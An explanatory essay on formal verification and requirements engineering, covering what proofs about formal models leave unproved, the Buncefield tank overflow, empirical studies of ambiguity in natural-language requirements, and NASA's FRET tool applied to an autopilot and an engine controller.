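# Validating formal models against the real system, and whether formal requirements are less ambiguous than natural-language ones

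## What a proof about a formal model leaves unproved

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system's design meets a written statement of what the system must do. Engineers use it where a failure would be costly or deadly. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes its use on ground robots, railway systems and ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Some researchers propose extending it to advanced AI under the name guaranteed safe AI.

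A proof about a formal model relates a written description of the system to a written statement of acceptable behaviour. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) cites Avra Cohn, who described computer chip verification as a relationship between two models, one of the chip and one of the designers' intentions. The proof leaves open whether the first model fits the actual chip and whether the second fits what the designers actually intended.

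In a small safety system, a pump fills a fuel tank, and a switch near the top of the tank cuts the pump off when the fuel reaches that level. A *requirement* states what a system must do or must never do, such as "the tank must never overflow". A *formal requirement* is a requirement written in a language with a mathematically fixed meaning. A *formal model* is a mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings can behave. In a very simple model of the pump and tank, time passes in moments, and the tank starts with less than 8 units of fuel and overflows at 10. While the pump runs, it adds at most 1 unit per moment. The switch registers whenever the fuel is at 8 units or above, and the controller then has the pump off at the next moment.

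### Traces and the temporal operators

A *trace* records a system's state at successive moments. The state is whatever the engineer has chosen to track, such as the fuel level and whether the pump is on. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about traces. Linear temporal logic, the variety that matters most here, goes back to Amir Pnueli's 1977 work on checking programs. It adds only a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions, which apply to traces that never end. In the table below, each trace lists four moments, the fourth state then repeats forever, and the formula applies from the first moment.

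| Operator | Formal requirement | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| always (□ or G) | always (no spill) | no spill, no spill, no spill, no spill | no spill, no spill, spill, no spill |
| eventually (◇ or F) | eventually (pump off) | on, on, off, on | on, on, on, on |
| next (○ or X) | next (pump off) | on, off, on, on | off, on, off, off |
| until (U) | (pump off) until (reset pressed) | off, off, on with reset pressed, on | off, on, on with reset pressed, on |

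Engineers nest operators such as "always" and "next" to get useful statements. For example, "Always (if the level is high, then next the pump is off)" gives the controller one moment to react whenever the level is high.

The temporal-logic operator "eventually" differs from the English word in that it has no deadline. *The role of formalism in system requirements* (Bruel, Ebersold and colleagues, 2019) uses an aircraft's landing gear as its running example. One of the requirements is that if the pilot pushes the handle down and it stays down, eventually the gears lock down and the doors close. A trace in which the gears lock an hour after touchdown satisfies this requirement.

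The formula "A until B" holds only if B eventually happens and A is true at every moment before it, so a pump that stays off forever because nobody presses reset violates the formula in the table. Logicians have a second operator, "weak until", that doesn't require B to happen. English uses "until" for both. IEC 61511-1 (2003), the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for the process industry, requires a safety system that has put a process into a safe state to keep it there "until a reset has been initiated", unless the plant's own specification directs otherwise. The drafters presumably did not mean to require anyone to press reset, so weak until is the right translation, but a translator has to notice the choice.

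### The proof and its two premises

*Verification* means showing that a model or program satisfies a formal requirement. A model M satisfies a requirement R, written M ⊨ R, if R holds on every trace M permits. A proof covers all of those traces, not just the ones a test tries.

For the pump, R is "always (fuel below 10)". When the fuel first reaches the switch, it is below 9, because it was below 8 one moment earlier. The pump may run for one more moment, which still leaves the fuel below 10. The pump is then off, and it stays off until someone draws fuel and the level falls below 8. It may then start again, and the same argument applies. So M satisfies R.

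Nothing follows from this about a pump made of steel without two further claims:

- *The model premise:* every behaviour of the real pump that matters is among the traces of M.
- *The requirement premise:* R captures what people meant, so that a pump satisfying R is a pump they would accept.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) names two ways a formal model and its requirements can fail. A *model gap* is a difference between the model and the world, and a *requirement gap* is a difference between the written requirements and what the responsible people want. A proof covers neither gap because it takes the model M and the requirements R as given.

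*Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023) states the model premise as a theorem for controllers. If the model contains every transition that the real system allows, the guarantee carries over to the real system. If the real system could violate the requirement, some sequence of real events would violate it, and because the model contains that sequence too, verification would have failed. If the model leaves out a real transition, this argument fails and the guarantee is lost. M may still permit things the real pump never does, which at worst makes a proof harder to find. For example, a pump that adds only half a unit per moment is still within "at most 1".

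One such event happened at the Buncefield oil depot in England on 11 December 2005. The depot's Tank 912 had the kind of cut-off described above, an independent high-level switch that was meant to close the incoming pipelines, though nobody had written a formal proof about the depot. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the causes, traces the switch's failure to a missing padlock. The switch had a lever for routine tests, and only the padlock held that lever in its working position. The firm that installed the switch seems to have thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and left it off, so after a test the lever could stay in or fall to a position where the switch didn't work. At 03:05 the ordinary gauge stuck, which also disabled its three alarms. By 05:37 petrol was running out of the tank's roof vents, and more than 250,000 litres escaped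 before the vapour exploded. Over 40 people were injured, and the fire burned for five days.

The pump model above contains the sentence "the switch registers whenever the fuel stands at 8 or above". With that sentence in M, the proof is correct, and it would have remained correct throughout the night at Buncefield while the real switch failed. If an engineer added a state in which the lever has dropped, verification would fail and produce a trace ending in a spill. But the engineer would first have to know about the lever, and the people who fitted the switch did not. Krentsel and colleagues make the more general point that a more detailed description of the world is still a model, so adding detail extends what the model covers without showing that nothing important is left out.

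The requirement premise can fail even when every part of the pump works correctly. Suppose the fuel reaches the switch, the pump stops, a tanker draws some fuel off, and the pump starts again by itself. The tank has not overflowed, so R holds. But a site that follows the IEC's rule would want the pump to stay off until somebody pressed reset, so that an operator could find out why the tank nearly overflowed. Nobody put that into R, so the proof doesn't cover it. A controller that never starts the pump would also satisfy R.

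It would be unfair to conclude that the formal work does nothing for the two premises. Writing a model down often drags assumptions into view. Platzer gives the example of a bouncing ball, with the claim that a ball starting at height H never sinks below the ground and never rises above H. Most people would accept this. As a formula it is false, because a ball that somebody throws upwards at the start goes higher than H. The formula becomes provable after Platzer adds that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls downwards and that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. So the attempt at proof turned a vague belief into a list of conditions, and anyone can now hold the list against a real ball. (A real ball fails the last condition. Platzer chose it to keep the notation short, and notes that somewhat more general versions are also provable.)

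Both premises are safe in some cases. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder that only has to produce the correct sum modulo 256. The model can contain all 65,536 pairs of inputs, and the requirement fits in one line. The premises can fail once somebody also cares about the adder's timing, power consumption or behaviour in the heat, and for a fuel depot they can fail from the start.

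*Validation* means checking the two premises, that the requirement matches what people want and that the model matches the real system. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, part of its systems engineering handbook, makes a similar distinction. Verification shows that a product complies with each "shall" statement, and validation shows that it "accomplishes the intended purpose in the intended environment". Usage varies across the literature, which causes some confusion. Bruel and colleagues use "validation" for assessing an implementation against its requirements, which NASA calls verification.

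Proof alone cannot validate a model. As a design grows more detailed, formal development tools generate small theorems called *proof obligations*. Proving them shows that each version of the model is consistent and preserves the properties of the previous version. It does not show that the developers are building the right system, as *Validation Obligations* (2021) points out. To check how well the model matches the machine, engineers compare its predictions with measurements, and the degree of agreement is called conformance. *Computational Logic* (2017), an overview of the field by supporters of formal proof, calls it a misconception that proof removes the need for testing.

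### Four ways for a requirement to be defective

Requirements go wrong in several ways, and a formal language helps with them very unequally.

A text is *ambiguous* if it has more than one reasonable reading. "The pump must be off when the level is high" could mean that the pump must stay off for as long as the level is high, or that it must switch off when the level becomes high. These readings need different formulas because a trace can satisfy one and violate the other. Consider the trace (low, on), (high, on), (high, off), (high, on), which gives the level and the pump state at each moment. It satisfies the switch-off reading because the level becomes high at the second moment and the pump is off at the third. It violates the as-long-as reading because the pump is on again at the fourth moment, while the level is still high.

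A requirement is *incomplete* when something is missing from it, such as the reset or any provision for a broken switch. Writing it in a formal language doesn't reveal the omission, because a requirement with a missing clause is still a valid formula, but one that also accepts traces people would reject. A checklist drawn from experience with earlier plants helps. The IEC standard has a long one for safety systems, which includes response times, trip points, the rules for resetting after a shutdown, and states that are safe one at a time but hazardous together.

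*Conflict* means that two statements cannot both hold. The usual example in the literature is a pump that removes water from a mine. One goal is that when the water is high, the pump is on at the next moment. The other is that when there is methane, the pump is off at the next moment, since a running pump could set off an explosion. A *solver* (a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold) finds nothing wrong with the pair, because both goals hold in a mine where high water and methane never coincide. When they do coincide, the pump would have to be on and off at once. Xia and colleagues call such a circumstance a boundary condition. They require that the goals be unsatisfiable in that circumstance, that dropping any one goal make the rest satisfiable again, and that the circumstance not be merely the negation of the goals.

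People can write conflicting goals in a formal language, but a program can search for the conflict, which is a real advantage over English. *ACoRe* (2023), a method for repairing such conflicts automatically, can propose weakening the water goal so that the pump has to run only when the water is high and there is no methane. This makes the goals consistent, but it also means that a mine with methane in it may flood, and the people responsible for the mine must decide whether that is acceptable.

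A *plain error* is a statement that is clear and wrong, and writing it in formal notation doesn't correct it. If an engineer types 12 for the switch height in a tank that overflows at 10, the requirement becomes "always (if the fuel is at 12 or above, then next the pump is off)". This has exactly one meaning, but it permits every spill.

Ambiguity is the only one of these four defects that a formal language rules out by construction. The definitions give one verdict for any formula and trace, so competent readers cannot disagree about it. But the English sentence behind the formula still has both its readings. Whoever chose the reading that the formula expresses may have done so deliberately or without noticing the other, and choosing without noticing is called *silent disambiguation*. People also have to use ordinary language to say what the symbols stand for in the world. For example, the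 formula is the same whether "high" describes the fuel or the reading of the switch. The accident at Buncefield happened because the two differed.

This is why researchers can agree on the logic and still disagree about what formalising achieves. Xia and colleagues consider formal goals a promising way to avoid the ambiguity of natural language. Krentsel and colleagues hold that formal methods "shift the gaps but do not close them", and warn that a sound proof over a misstated requirement persuasively certifies the wrong thing. Bruel and colleagues describe natural language as understandable but imprecise. Part of the worry is that an operator or a maintenance contractor can object to an English sentence about a pump, but far fewer readers could object to a formula in temporal logic. Formalising could remove ambiguity, or it could move the error to where fewer people can see it. Much depends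 on whether translators notice a second reading of a requirement and ask about it. Their first chance to do so comes before anyone writes a formula, when they split a broad safety goal into smaller statements in plain English.

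## Breaking a safety requirement down in natural language

Before writing a formula, engineers usually break a safety requirement down in ordinary language, a step called *natural-language breakdown*. The work starts from a hazard, such as fuel spilling from a tank and catching fire. Someone writes a high-level requirement that would rule the hazard out, and engineers split it into smaller statements containing the word "shall", each narrow enough for a tester to check. They number the statements and record the parent of each one, so that a reader can trace any detail back to the hazard. A reviewer then accepts or rejects the statements one by one.

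For the pump and tank described above, part of the result might look like this:

- Hazard: fuel spills from the tank and catches fire.
- R1 (from the hazard): The tank shall never overflow.
- R1.1 (from R1): The switch shall register when the fuel passes 8 units.
- R1.2 (from R1): When the switch registers, the controller shall send the pump a stop command, and it shall confirm the stop.
- R1.3 (from R1): The alarm shall sound when the level is high.
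- R1.4 (from R1): If the switch has failed or the gauge has stuck and the pump is running, the controller shall alert the operator.

R1 is fairly clear. Each split brings in new words, though, and several of them have a second reasonable reading.

| Phrase | One reading | Another reading | A case where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "passes 8 units" | reaches 8 | rises above 8 | the fuel is at exactly 8 |
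| "it shall confirm" | the controller confirms | the pump confirms | the command never reaches the pump |
| "sound when" | sound once, as the level becomes high | sound for as long as the level is high | the operator returns a minute later |
| "the level is high" | the fuel is high | the switch reports that it is high | the switch is broken |
| "failed or stuck and running" | (failed or stuck) and running | failed, or (stuck and running) | the switch fails while the pump is idle |

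The earlier proof assumed a switch that registers at 8 units or above, and a change at that boundary value alone is enough to invalidate it. If the installer fits a switch that registers only above 8, the fuel can rise from 7 to 8 without the switch registering. The switch then registers at 9, but the fuel reaches 10 before the pump is off, and the tank overflows at 10.

Recording each requirement's parent doesn't catch this. The record shows that R1.1 came from R1, but we need to know whether R1.1 to R1.4, together with the facts about the tank, imply R1. Nobody can determine that until each ambiguous phrase is given a single meaning. Five phrases with two readings each give 2⁵ = 32 different systems, all with the same requirement numbers and parents.

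The writer of an ambiguous requirement often has only one reading in mind. Berry (2007), in *Ambiguity in NL Requirements Documents*, calls this subconscious ambiguation. A reader can also settle on one reading without noticing the others. When both happen with the same phrase, neither person has a reason to ask about it, even if they understand it differently.

### A railway company's search rules and its reviewers

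Companies mostly rely on people to find such phrases. Under the European railway software standard EN 50128, requirements must be clear, precise, unequivocal and testable, and verification engineers at railway companies review every requirements document for defects. In *Detecting Requirements Defects with NLP Patterns*, Ferrari, Gori and colleagues tested how far software could help with this review at the signalling business of the train manufacturer Alstom.

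One of the company's verification engineers wrote search rules for ten kinds of defect. *Using NLP to Detect Requirements Defects* (Rosadini, Ferrari and colleagues, 2017), an earlier account of the same work, gives examples. The pronoun rule matches two or more noun phrases followed by a pronoun, as when a system sends a message to a receiver "and it provides an acknowledge message". One of the and/or rules matches an adjective in front of two joined nouns, as in "structured approaches and platforms", where the platforms may or may not be structured. Other rules match vague expressions from a list of 446, names that look like glossary terms but are missing from the glossary, and passive verbs, since "the system shall be shut down" leaves open who does it. No rule covers boundary values or the difference between "when" and "while", so the rules would miss those two problems in the tank document.

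In a pilot on 241 requirements, the rules flagged 106 of the 120 that the same engineer had rejected by hand. The main test used 1,866 requirements for a larger railway system, including interlocking, which sets signals and moves track switches, and automatic train protection, which enforces speed limits. A colleague with ten years of reviewing experience had read these requirements before anyone planned the study, and had rejected about 90 of them. The rules caught 76 of the rejected requirements and missed 13. But they also flagged 1,232 that the reviewer had accepted, so their precision (the share of flagged requirements that are defective) was under 6%, compared with about 5% for flagging requirements at random.

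Two engineers then independently read everything the rules had flagged. A phrase counted as defective if either thought so, and they agreed closely. One of them later added rules to discard predictable false alarms, such as the "it" in "it shall be possible" and the "near" in "near miss".

| Who judged the flagged requirements | Flagged | Judged defective | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experienced reviewer, before the study | 1,308 | 76 | 5.81% |
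| Two engineers reading the flagged phrases | 1,308 | 1,012 | 77.37% |
| The same two, after the discard rules | 1,217 | 1,012 | 83.16% |

The jump from 76 to 1,012 comes entirely from disagreement between people, because neither the document nor the flags had changed. The experienced reviewer told his colleague that he knew the project well enough to resolve some ambiguities and tolerate others. For example, he had accepted a requirement that the purchaser be able to adjust certain timings so that registration happens "as effectively as possible", because later requirements clarified what that meant.

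The figure of 1,012 is not a reliable count of the defects. One of the two engineers had written the rules, and Rosadini and colleagues report that she said this had made her a stricter judge. The engineers also did not reread the requirements that the rules had not flagged, so the number of linguistic defects in those is unknown.

The requirements that the rules missed were often wrong in substance. One called for a brake symbol that is green when the brake is not active and grey when the brake is not active. Another specified a communication protocol that the engineers considered impossible to use there. Finding the second kind of mistake requires someone who knows railways. SREE, a simpler tool that searches for words on a list, missed only 3 of the rejected requirements but flagged 85% of the document, so relying on it would save a reviewer little reading.

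Another limit of the study is that Ferrari and colleagues had no safety requirements in their data, because the company puts those in separate documents and handles them through an independent safety assessment.

### How much damage ambiguity does

If two strict readers can find fault with more than half of a working company's requirements, either the company is in serious trouble or most of the faults are harmless. Few researchers have checked whether such faults cause harm. Frattini, Fucci and colleagues (2024) report in *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality* that only 18% of the publications in their earlier review had determined the effects of requirements defects empirically.

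*Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (de Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) studies a failed Dutch-language project to build a complex data-processing system. The project took about 21 person-years and used four times its estimated hours. It was cancelled in May 2009 after an independent test team found over 100 blocking issues. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many of them.

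The document was ambiguous. Three professionals who didn't know the project each wrote down how they interpreted 102 of its 279 requirements, then compared their interpretations. They disagreed on 66 of the 102, and on 25 of these all three interpretations differed. Two reviewers using a checklist found ambiguity in just over 80. A parsing program found more than one grammatical structure in 94, with an average of 33 structures per requirement, though people never notice most of those.

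de Bruijn and Dekkers then looked for the causes of 40 of the 109 most serious issues that concerned the requirements. They included all five that looked like the result of ambiguity and chose the other 35 at random. They blamed ambiguity only if the software satisfied one valid reading, the testers rejected it because of another valid reading, and clearer wording would have prevented the dispute. They also excluded cases where the testers merely preferred a different design.

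One issue out of 40 met these conditions. It concerned a requirement that batch programs finish "within a reasonable time frame", and the testers found them too slow. The repair took roughly 550 hours, about 2% of the project's overrun. In 27 of the 40 cases, the contractor acknowledged that the software behaved wrongly. The researchers looked more closely at 13 of those 27 and found no requirement behind 9 of them. Five other issues in the sample also had no matching requirement. So missing requirements caused more disputes than ambiguous ones, at least in this project.

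Philippo and colleagues reached a similar result in 2013 with a successful project. Ribeiro's doctoral thesis, *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents* (2016), reports that the project had 205 requirements and that its developers tested it continually. Ambiguous requirements had caused three of the 100 defects Philippo examined, and all three were cheap to repair.

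Ribeiro objects that random sampling is a poor way to find something rare and expensive. This seems right. In the Dutch project, a single disastrous issue that didn't look like ambiguity at first sight had only a 35 in 104 chance of entering the sample, so the researchers would probably have missed it.

Ribeiro searched whole documents from three other projects for kinds of ambiguity that people tend not to notice, such as a misplaced "only", unclear pronouns, and plurals like "all lights have a switch", which could mean one switch each or one switch for all of them. The documents averaged one such ambiguity every 15 pages. Ribeiro then showed the potentially most harmful ones to each project's chief requirements engineer and asked whether anybody had read them differently, and what had happened as a result. None of these ambiguities had caused expensive damage. Ribeiro and Berry (2020),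 in *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, attribute this to silent disambiguation, in which the engineers all seem to have settled on the same reading without noticing that there was another.

This is better evidence than a random sample, because the search was designed to prove the earlier studies wrong and failed. But it covers only three projects and depends on what one senior person in each knew and remembered.

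In an experiment by Frattini and colleagues, 25 participants from industry and universities each read four one-sentence requirements. Working only from the sentence, they drew a domain model for each one, which is a diagram of the things the sentence involves and the links between them. One sentence had no planted defect, one had a passive verb, one had an ambiguous pronoun and one had both. In the sentence with both, a research object is stored in a database "if it contains a CC license". Grammatically, "it" could be the object, its file format or the database, and the passive verb leaves out which part of the system stores the object.

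Every participant worked on all four sentences, so the researchers could compare each person's work across sentences. The researchers also recorded each person's experience and knowledge of the subject. The ambiguous pronouns had a strong effect, particularly in leading people to link the wrong things, while the passive voice had only a minor effect.

In the main test, the search rules at Alstom flagged 3,565 phrases, including 1,317 passive verbs and only 391 pronouns. The case against the passive voice had rested largely on one experiment with 15 students, in which those who read passive sentences missed more of the links. *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (2024) describes a more cautious analysis of the same data. It estimates that the passive voice leads to more missing links in about 34% of cases, fewer in 17% and the same number in 48%. This weakens the case for flagging passive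 verbs, and a company would probably use its reviewing time better by starting with the pronouns.

### Why engineers still rank ambiguity as severe

People who write safety-critical software regard ambiguity as a serious problem. For *Practitioners' perceptions on requirements smells*, Gentili and Falessi (2025) interviewed ten experienced staff at MBDA Italy, a defence company, about twelve types of requirements defect. Eight placed ambiguity among the three most severe types, and seven among the three most frequent. A follow-up survey of the company's whole software engineering department of 122 people got 58 usable answers. Respondents divided 100 points among ten types of defect by severity, and another 100 by frequency. Ambiguity ranked first for frequency and at the top for severity, where the difference from unverifiability (a requirement that nobody can test) was not statistically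 significant.

These are opinions and could be wrong. The contractor on the Dutch project was equally sure that ambiguity was to blame, but the evidence supported that for one issue in 40. An ambiguous sentence is easy to point at after a failure, whereas a missing requirement has no text to point at. But the engineers at MBDA also work on different systems. Half of the respondents had experience with hard real-time software, where a late answer counts as a failure. One interviewee described a computation that the requirements said should have high priority and run fast. Such wording gives testers no clear limit to check, so the system can pass its tests and then malfunction in use. The "reasonable time frame" in the Dutch project was nearly the same defect and led to 550 hours of tuning, but in a weapon or an aircraft such a defect could kill people.

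Discussion with the customer probably explains part of the difference. The Dutch contractor knew from the start that the document was unclear, and the project spent 180 hours on workshops with the customer to clarify it. De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that a document that looks bad is safer in this respect than one that looks good, because readers of a polished document stop asking questions.

Conversation can't be the whole explanation, however. The Dutch test team had little contact with the developers and judged the software against the original document, yet the sample contained almost no clashes between the testers' and developers' readings. Shared background may matter as much as conversation, since people with similar training tend to interpret the same sentence in the same way. This seems to have happened among the engineers in Ribeiro's three projects.

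Both protections are often missing in safety work. A supplier under contract may have only the text to go on, and in a dispute the two sides have reason to prefer different readings. Berry compares requirements documents with contracts and laws, which also have to anticipate every contingency in ordinary language and have the same kinds of ambiguity. A certification assessor may never have attended the workshops. The Alstom reviewer could accept a vague requirement because he knew the project, but an outside assessor's position is closer to that of the two engineers who rejected it.

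Misread requirements about rare hazards are harder to catch, because ordinary use doesn't reveal the mistake. Somebody will notice slow batch processing within days. But if a programmer misreads R1.4 so that the controller reports a failed switch only while the pump is running, the software will appear to work until a switch fails while the pump is idle, and even then the only symptom is a missing alert. Shared background doesn't help if the shared reading is wrong. At Buncefield, the firm that fitted the switch seems to have had a settled but mistaken view of what the padlock was for.

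Better wording can remove much of the ambiguity with little effort. De Bruijn and Dekkers rewrote five of the ambiguous requirements in about half a day, using published advice on avoiding ambiguity, and their average length grew from 25 words to 46. The panel then found a single reading for four of the five. The fifth still contained a vague word, and making it precise would have forced a particular design on the contractor. If two-thirds of all 279 requirements were ambiguous, as in the sample, rewriting them at that speed would have taken around 18 working days, compared with nearly 70 for the one slow batch process. But the half day did not include asking the customer whether the new sentences expressed what they wanted.

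## Turning a requirement into a formal statement

Formalising a requirement forces somebody to pick one reading of it. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, or FRET, is a free program that helps engineers make that choice. They write requirements in FRETISH, a *controlled natural language*, or restricted form of English, in which each permitted sentence pattern has a defined meaning. FRET translates each sentence into temporal logic and explains it in ordinary English and with a diagram. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which applies the tool to a robot that helps people get dressed, lists earlier uses in aerospace, robotics and medical devices.

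A FRETISH sentence has five main fields, arranged around the word "shall". For the pump and tank, they could contain the following:

| Field | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | the modes of operation in which the requirement applies | in filling mode |
| Condition | what sets the requirement off | if level_high |
| Component | which part of the system must comply | Controller |
| Timing | when the response must hold | at the next timepoint |
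| Response | what must then be true | satisfy pump_off |

The whole sentence reads "in filling mode if level_high Controller shall at the next timepoint satisfy pump_off". Without the scope, "in filling mode", the requirement applies to the entire run. The word "if" has a narrower meaning than in English, and even the people who built the tool have misunderstood it. The controller must respond when the condition becomes true, or at the start if the condition already holds then, but nothing new is required while the condition stays true.

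### The autopilot requirement AP-003c

In 2016 Lockheed Martin presented ten challenge problems for testing verification tools. Each has requirements in plain English and a design in Simulink, a program for drawing control systems as block diagrams. One is an autopilot for the de Havilland Beaver, a single-engined propeller aeroplane. In its roll-hold mode, the autopilot keeps the aeroplane banked at a chosen angle, the roll hold reference. Requirement AP-003c applies when a pilot switches the mode on during a steep bank. If the actual roll angle is over 30 degrees "at the time of roll hold mode engagement", the reference must be 30 degrees in the same direction.

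In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues describe how their team at NASA formalised this sentence. Shorter names make their versions easier to compare. Here, *steep* means that the roll angle is over 30 degrees in either direction, *ref30* means that the reference is 30 degrees in the direction of the roll, and *engaged* means that roll hold is engaged. The arrow ⇒ means "if the left side is true, so is the right".

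- Version 1: If steep & engaged Autopilot shall immediately satisfy ref30.
- Version 2: Autopilot shall always satisfy (steep & engaged) ⇒ ref30.
- Version 3: When in roll_hold mode Autopilot shall immediately satisfy steep ⇒ ref30.

Version 1 requires the 30-degree reference when the combined condition becomes true, and version 2 whenever it is true. Version 3 checks the roll angle only on entry into roll-hold mode. Suppose a pilot engages the mode at 28 degrees and the aeroplane then rolls further. If "engaged" means that the mode is on, the versions give three different verdicts:

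| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-hold mode | off | on | on | on |
| Roll angle | 28° | 28° | 33° | 34° |
| Version 1 requires ref30 | no | no | yes | no |
| Version 2 requires ref30 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Version 3 requires ref30 | no | no | no | no |

Version 3 matches the English, since the roll angle was under 30 degrees when the pilot engaged the mode. The other two would make the autopilot change its target because of something that happened afterwards.

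Whether the three versions disagree depends on what "engaged" stands for. If it is true only at the moment the mode switches on, they agree on every trace, because a mode can't switch on at two successive moments. FRET can't determine which meaning the writer intended, because it represents "engaged" only as a variable that is true or false.

The team found the problem with version 1 through FRET's explanations and its simulator. The simulator lets a user set each variable to true or false, moment by moment, and colours the requirement green if the trace satisfies it and red if not. The team made "steep & engaged" true for two moments in a row and ref30 true only at the first. Version 1 stayed green, and they realised that they had wanted ref30 to be true at both moments. Version 2 turned red on the same trace.

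No tool reported an error in version 2. The team noticed that the variable "engaged" contained an implicit statement about time, which they could make explicit in FRETISH's field for modes. A NASA presentation describes the ambiguity of AP-003c as a choice between two readings, with the rule applying either every time the conditions hold (version 2) or only when they become true (version 1). The team ended up with a third reading, so listing the readings of a sentence doesn't guarantee that the list includes the right one.

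Mavridou and colleagues report that Nejati and colleagues (2019) had already formalised the same sentence differently, as a rule that the reference is 30 whenever the roll angle is above 30. This rule leaves out the moment of engagement, so it applies even while roll hold is off. It also does not cover rolls in the negative direction.

Version 3 also has a gap, because it fixes the reference only at the instant of entry. An autopilot could satisfy it by setting the reference to 30 degrees for one time step and 90 for the next. Most readers of the English would presumably expect the reference to stay where it was set. Unless another requirement covers this, the formal statement is weaker than what they understood.

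The team then checked version 3 against the Simulink design with Kind 2, a model checker, which searches a model for behaviour that violates a requirement. It immediately found a violation. In its counterexample, the aeroplane is level with the mode off, and 0.025 seconds later it is at −90 degrees with the mode on. The reference should be −30, but the design set it to 0, the roll angle one step earlier. No Beaver rolls that fast, but the fault doesn't depend on a fast roll. The component copies the previous roll angle, so it would also set a reference of 40 degrees for an aeroplane in a steady 40-degree bank.

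For version 4, the team replaced the 30 degrees with the previous roll angle, and Kind 2 proved that the design satisfies it. But version 4 no longer contains the limit that AP-003c was about, so an autopilot that holds a 60-degree bank complies with it. Mavridou and colleagues blame version 3's failure on an incomplete or faulty model. Version 4 is useful as a description of what the design does, but anyone who filed its proof as evidence for AP-003c would be treating a fault in the design as the requirement.

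### What the ten problems yielded

The ten problems contain 74 requirements, and the team captured 69 of them in FRETISH. Only one of the other five was left out because the language couldn't express it. It describes an output after ten seconds of constant input, and FRETISH had no way to state that a condition must persist for a length of time. Another requirement concerned something outside the Simulink model, and the team considered a third trivial. The last two were so unclear that the team couldn't interpret them even with a control engineer's help.

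FRETISH also had no way to refer to a variable's previous value, which several requirements needed. The team defined extra variables outside FRETISH to hold these values. The solvers handle only single numbers, so one English requirement about a three-by-three matrix became nine formal ones.

The paper says that requirements which looked straightforward raised many questions about their exact meaning, but it doesn't count the ambiguities. The closest it comes to a count is its verification results. Kind 2 analysed 64 of the formal requirements, proved 23, found counterexamples to 23 and reached no answer on 18. A counterexample can come from a bad requirement or a bad design, and people have to work out which.

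In another of the ten problems, the requirements were at fault. The autopilot must move from its transition state to standby when the pilot is in control, and from transition to its nominal state when the system is supported and the sensor data is good. All of these conditions can hold at once, and the autopilot can't enter both states. Each requirement is clear by itself, but the two conflict, as in the flooded mine. The researchers could see the problem without looking at the design. They added "and the pilot is not in control" to the second requirement, which then passed. This gives the pilot priority, which sounds right, but it is a decision about how the aircraft should behave, and somebody responsible for the aircraft should confirm it.

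At the time, FRET offered 112 combinations of scope, condition and timing, and the team used seven. Three-quarters of the formal requirements had the simplest form, "the component shall always satisfy R". So AP-003c is harder than a typical requirement, and its three rewrites don't show how much work an average one takes.

### An engine controller and ten months of meetings

The NASA team applied its own tool to published problems. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021), in *FRETting about Requirements*, report the first use of FRET on an industrial case by researchers who had not helped develop it. United Technologies Research Center in Ireland gave them 14 English requirements and 20 test cases for software that controls an airliner's engine. They met the company's engineers for an hour a month over ten months, with extra meetings when necessary, and produced 42 formal requirements.

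Fourteen of the 42 FRETISH requirements closely copy the English. In the first English requirement, the controller must satisfy its control objectives under sensor faults while tracking pilot commands. In FRETISH this became "if ((sensorfaults) & (trackingPilotCommands)) Controller shall satisfy (controlObjectives)". FRET accepts the sentence and produces a formula, but each vague phrase is now an undefined variable.

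The copying also introduced meanings that nobody had discussed. None of the 14 sentences specifies a timing, so FRET assumes "eventually", and a controller would comply even if it met its objectives an hour after the sensor failed. Under two of the English requirements, the controller must switch "appropriately" between its normal mode and a mode that prevents the engine from stalling. The formal versions only require a change to one mode or the other, so a controller that always picks the wrong mode satisfies them.

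The substance is in the other 28, which the researchers attached to the first 14 as "child" requirements. For the first requirement, the details came from several places:

| English | Formal detail | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| "sensor faults" | a reading too far from its normal value, or no reading | test cases |
| "tracking pilot commands" | the pilot's input sets a new thrust, and the engine reaches it | test cases, which the engineers matched to the phrase |
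| "control objectives", followed by three examples | those three and no others | meetings |
| no mention | applies once the gap between the reference and observed sensor values exceeds one limit, until it falls below another | meetings |

The notation showed the researchers where these facts were missing, but it did not supply them. A bare variable called "sensorfaults" is a more obvious gap than the phrase "under sensor faults". FRET's diagrams also gave both sides something to check during the meetings. The company's engineers said the tool was useful because it "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of the English. Farrell and colleagues say that much of the detail came from discussions and was not in any existing document, and they admit that they misunderstood some of the text at first.

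It is hard to say how much the notation contributed, because no comparison team spent ten months discussing the same 14 sentences in plain English. Some of the questions would surely have come up anyway. A careful reader might well ask whether "e.g." introduces a few examples or the whole list. The missing start and stop limits seem less likely to have been noticed without a form that has a field for timing.

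The company checked the child requirements for errors and omissions, but the published versions still contain a doubtful condition of the form "too high or too low or no reading and new thrust commanded and old thrust observed", with no brackets around the three kinds of fault. By the usual convention in logic, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so the two thrust conditions apply only to a sensor that gives no reading. The researchers almost certainly meant them to apply to all three faults, which they treat as a group elsewhere in the paper. The tank document's "failed or stuck and running" has the same structure. A program given either condition would apply its own convention without flagging the ambiguity, which a person reading the English might notice.

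The formal requirement also doesn't match the first test case, which describes a sensor at most R per cent away from its normal value, while the requirement covers a sensor more than R away. The engineers may have settled this in a meeting, since the paper's description of the controller calls a sensor faulty if it deviates too far. But Farrell and colleagues don't list this mismatch among the ambiguities they resolved.

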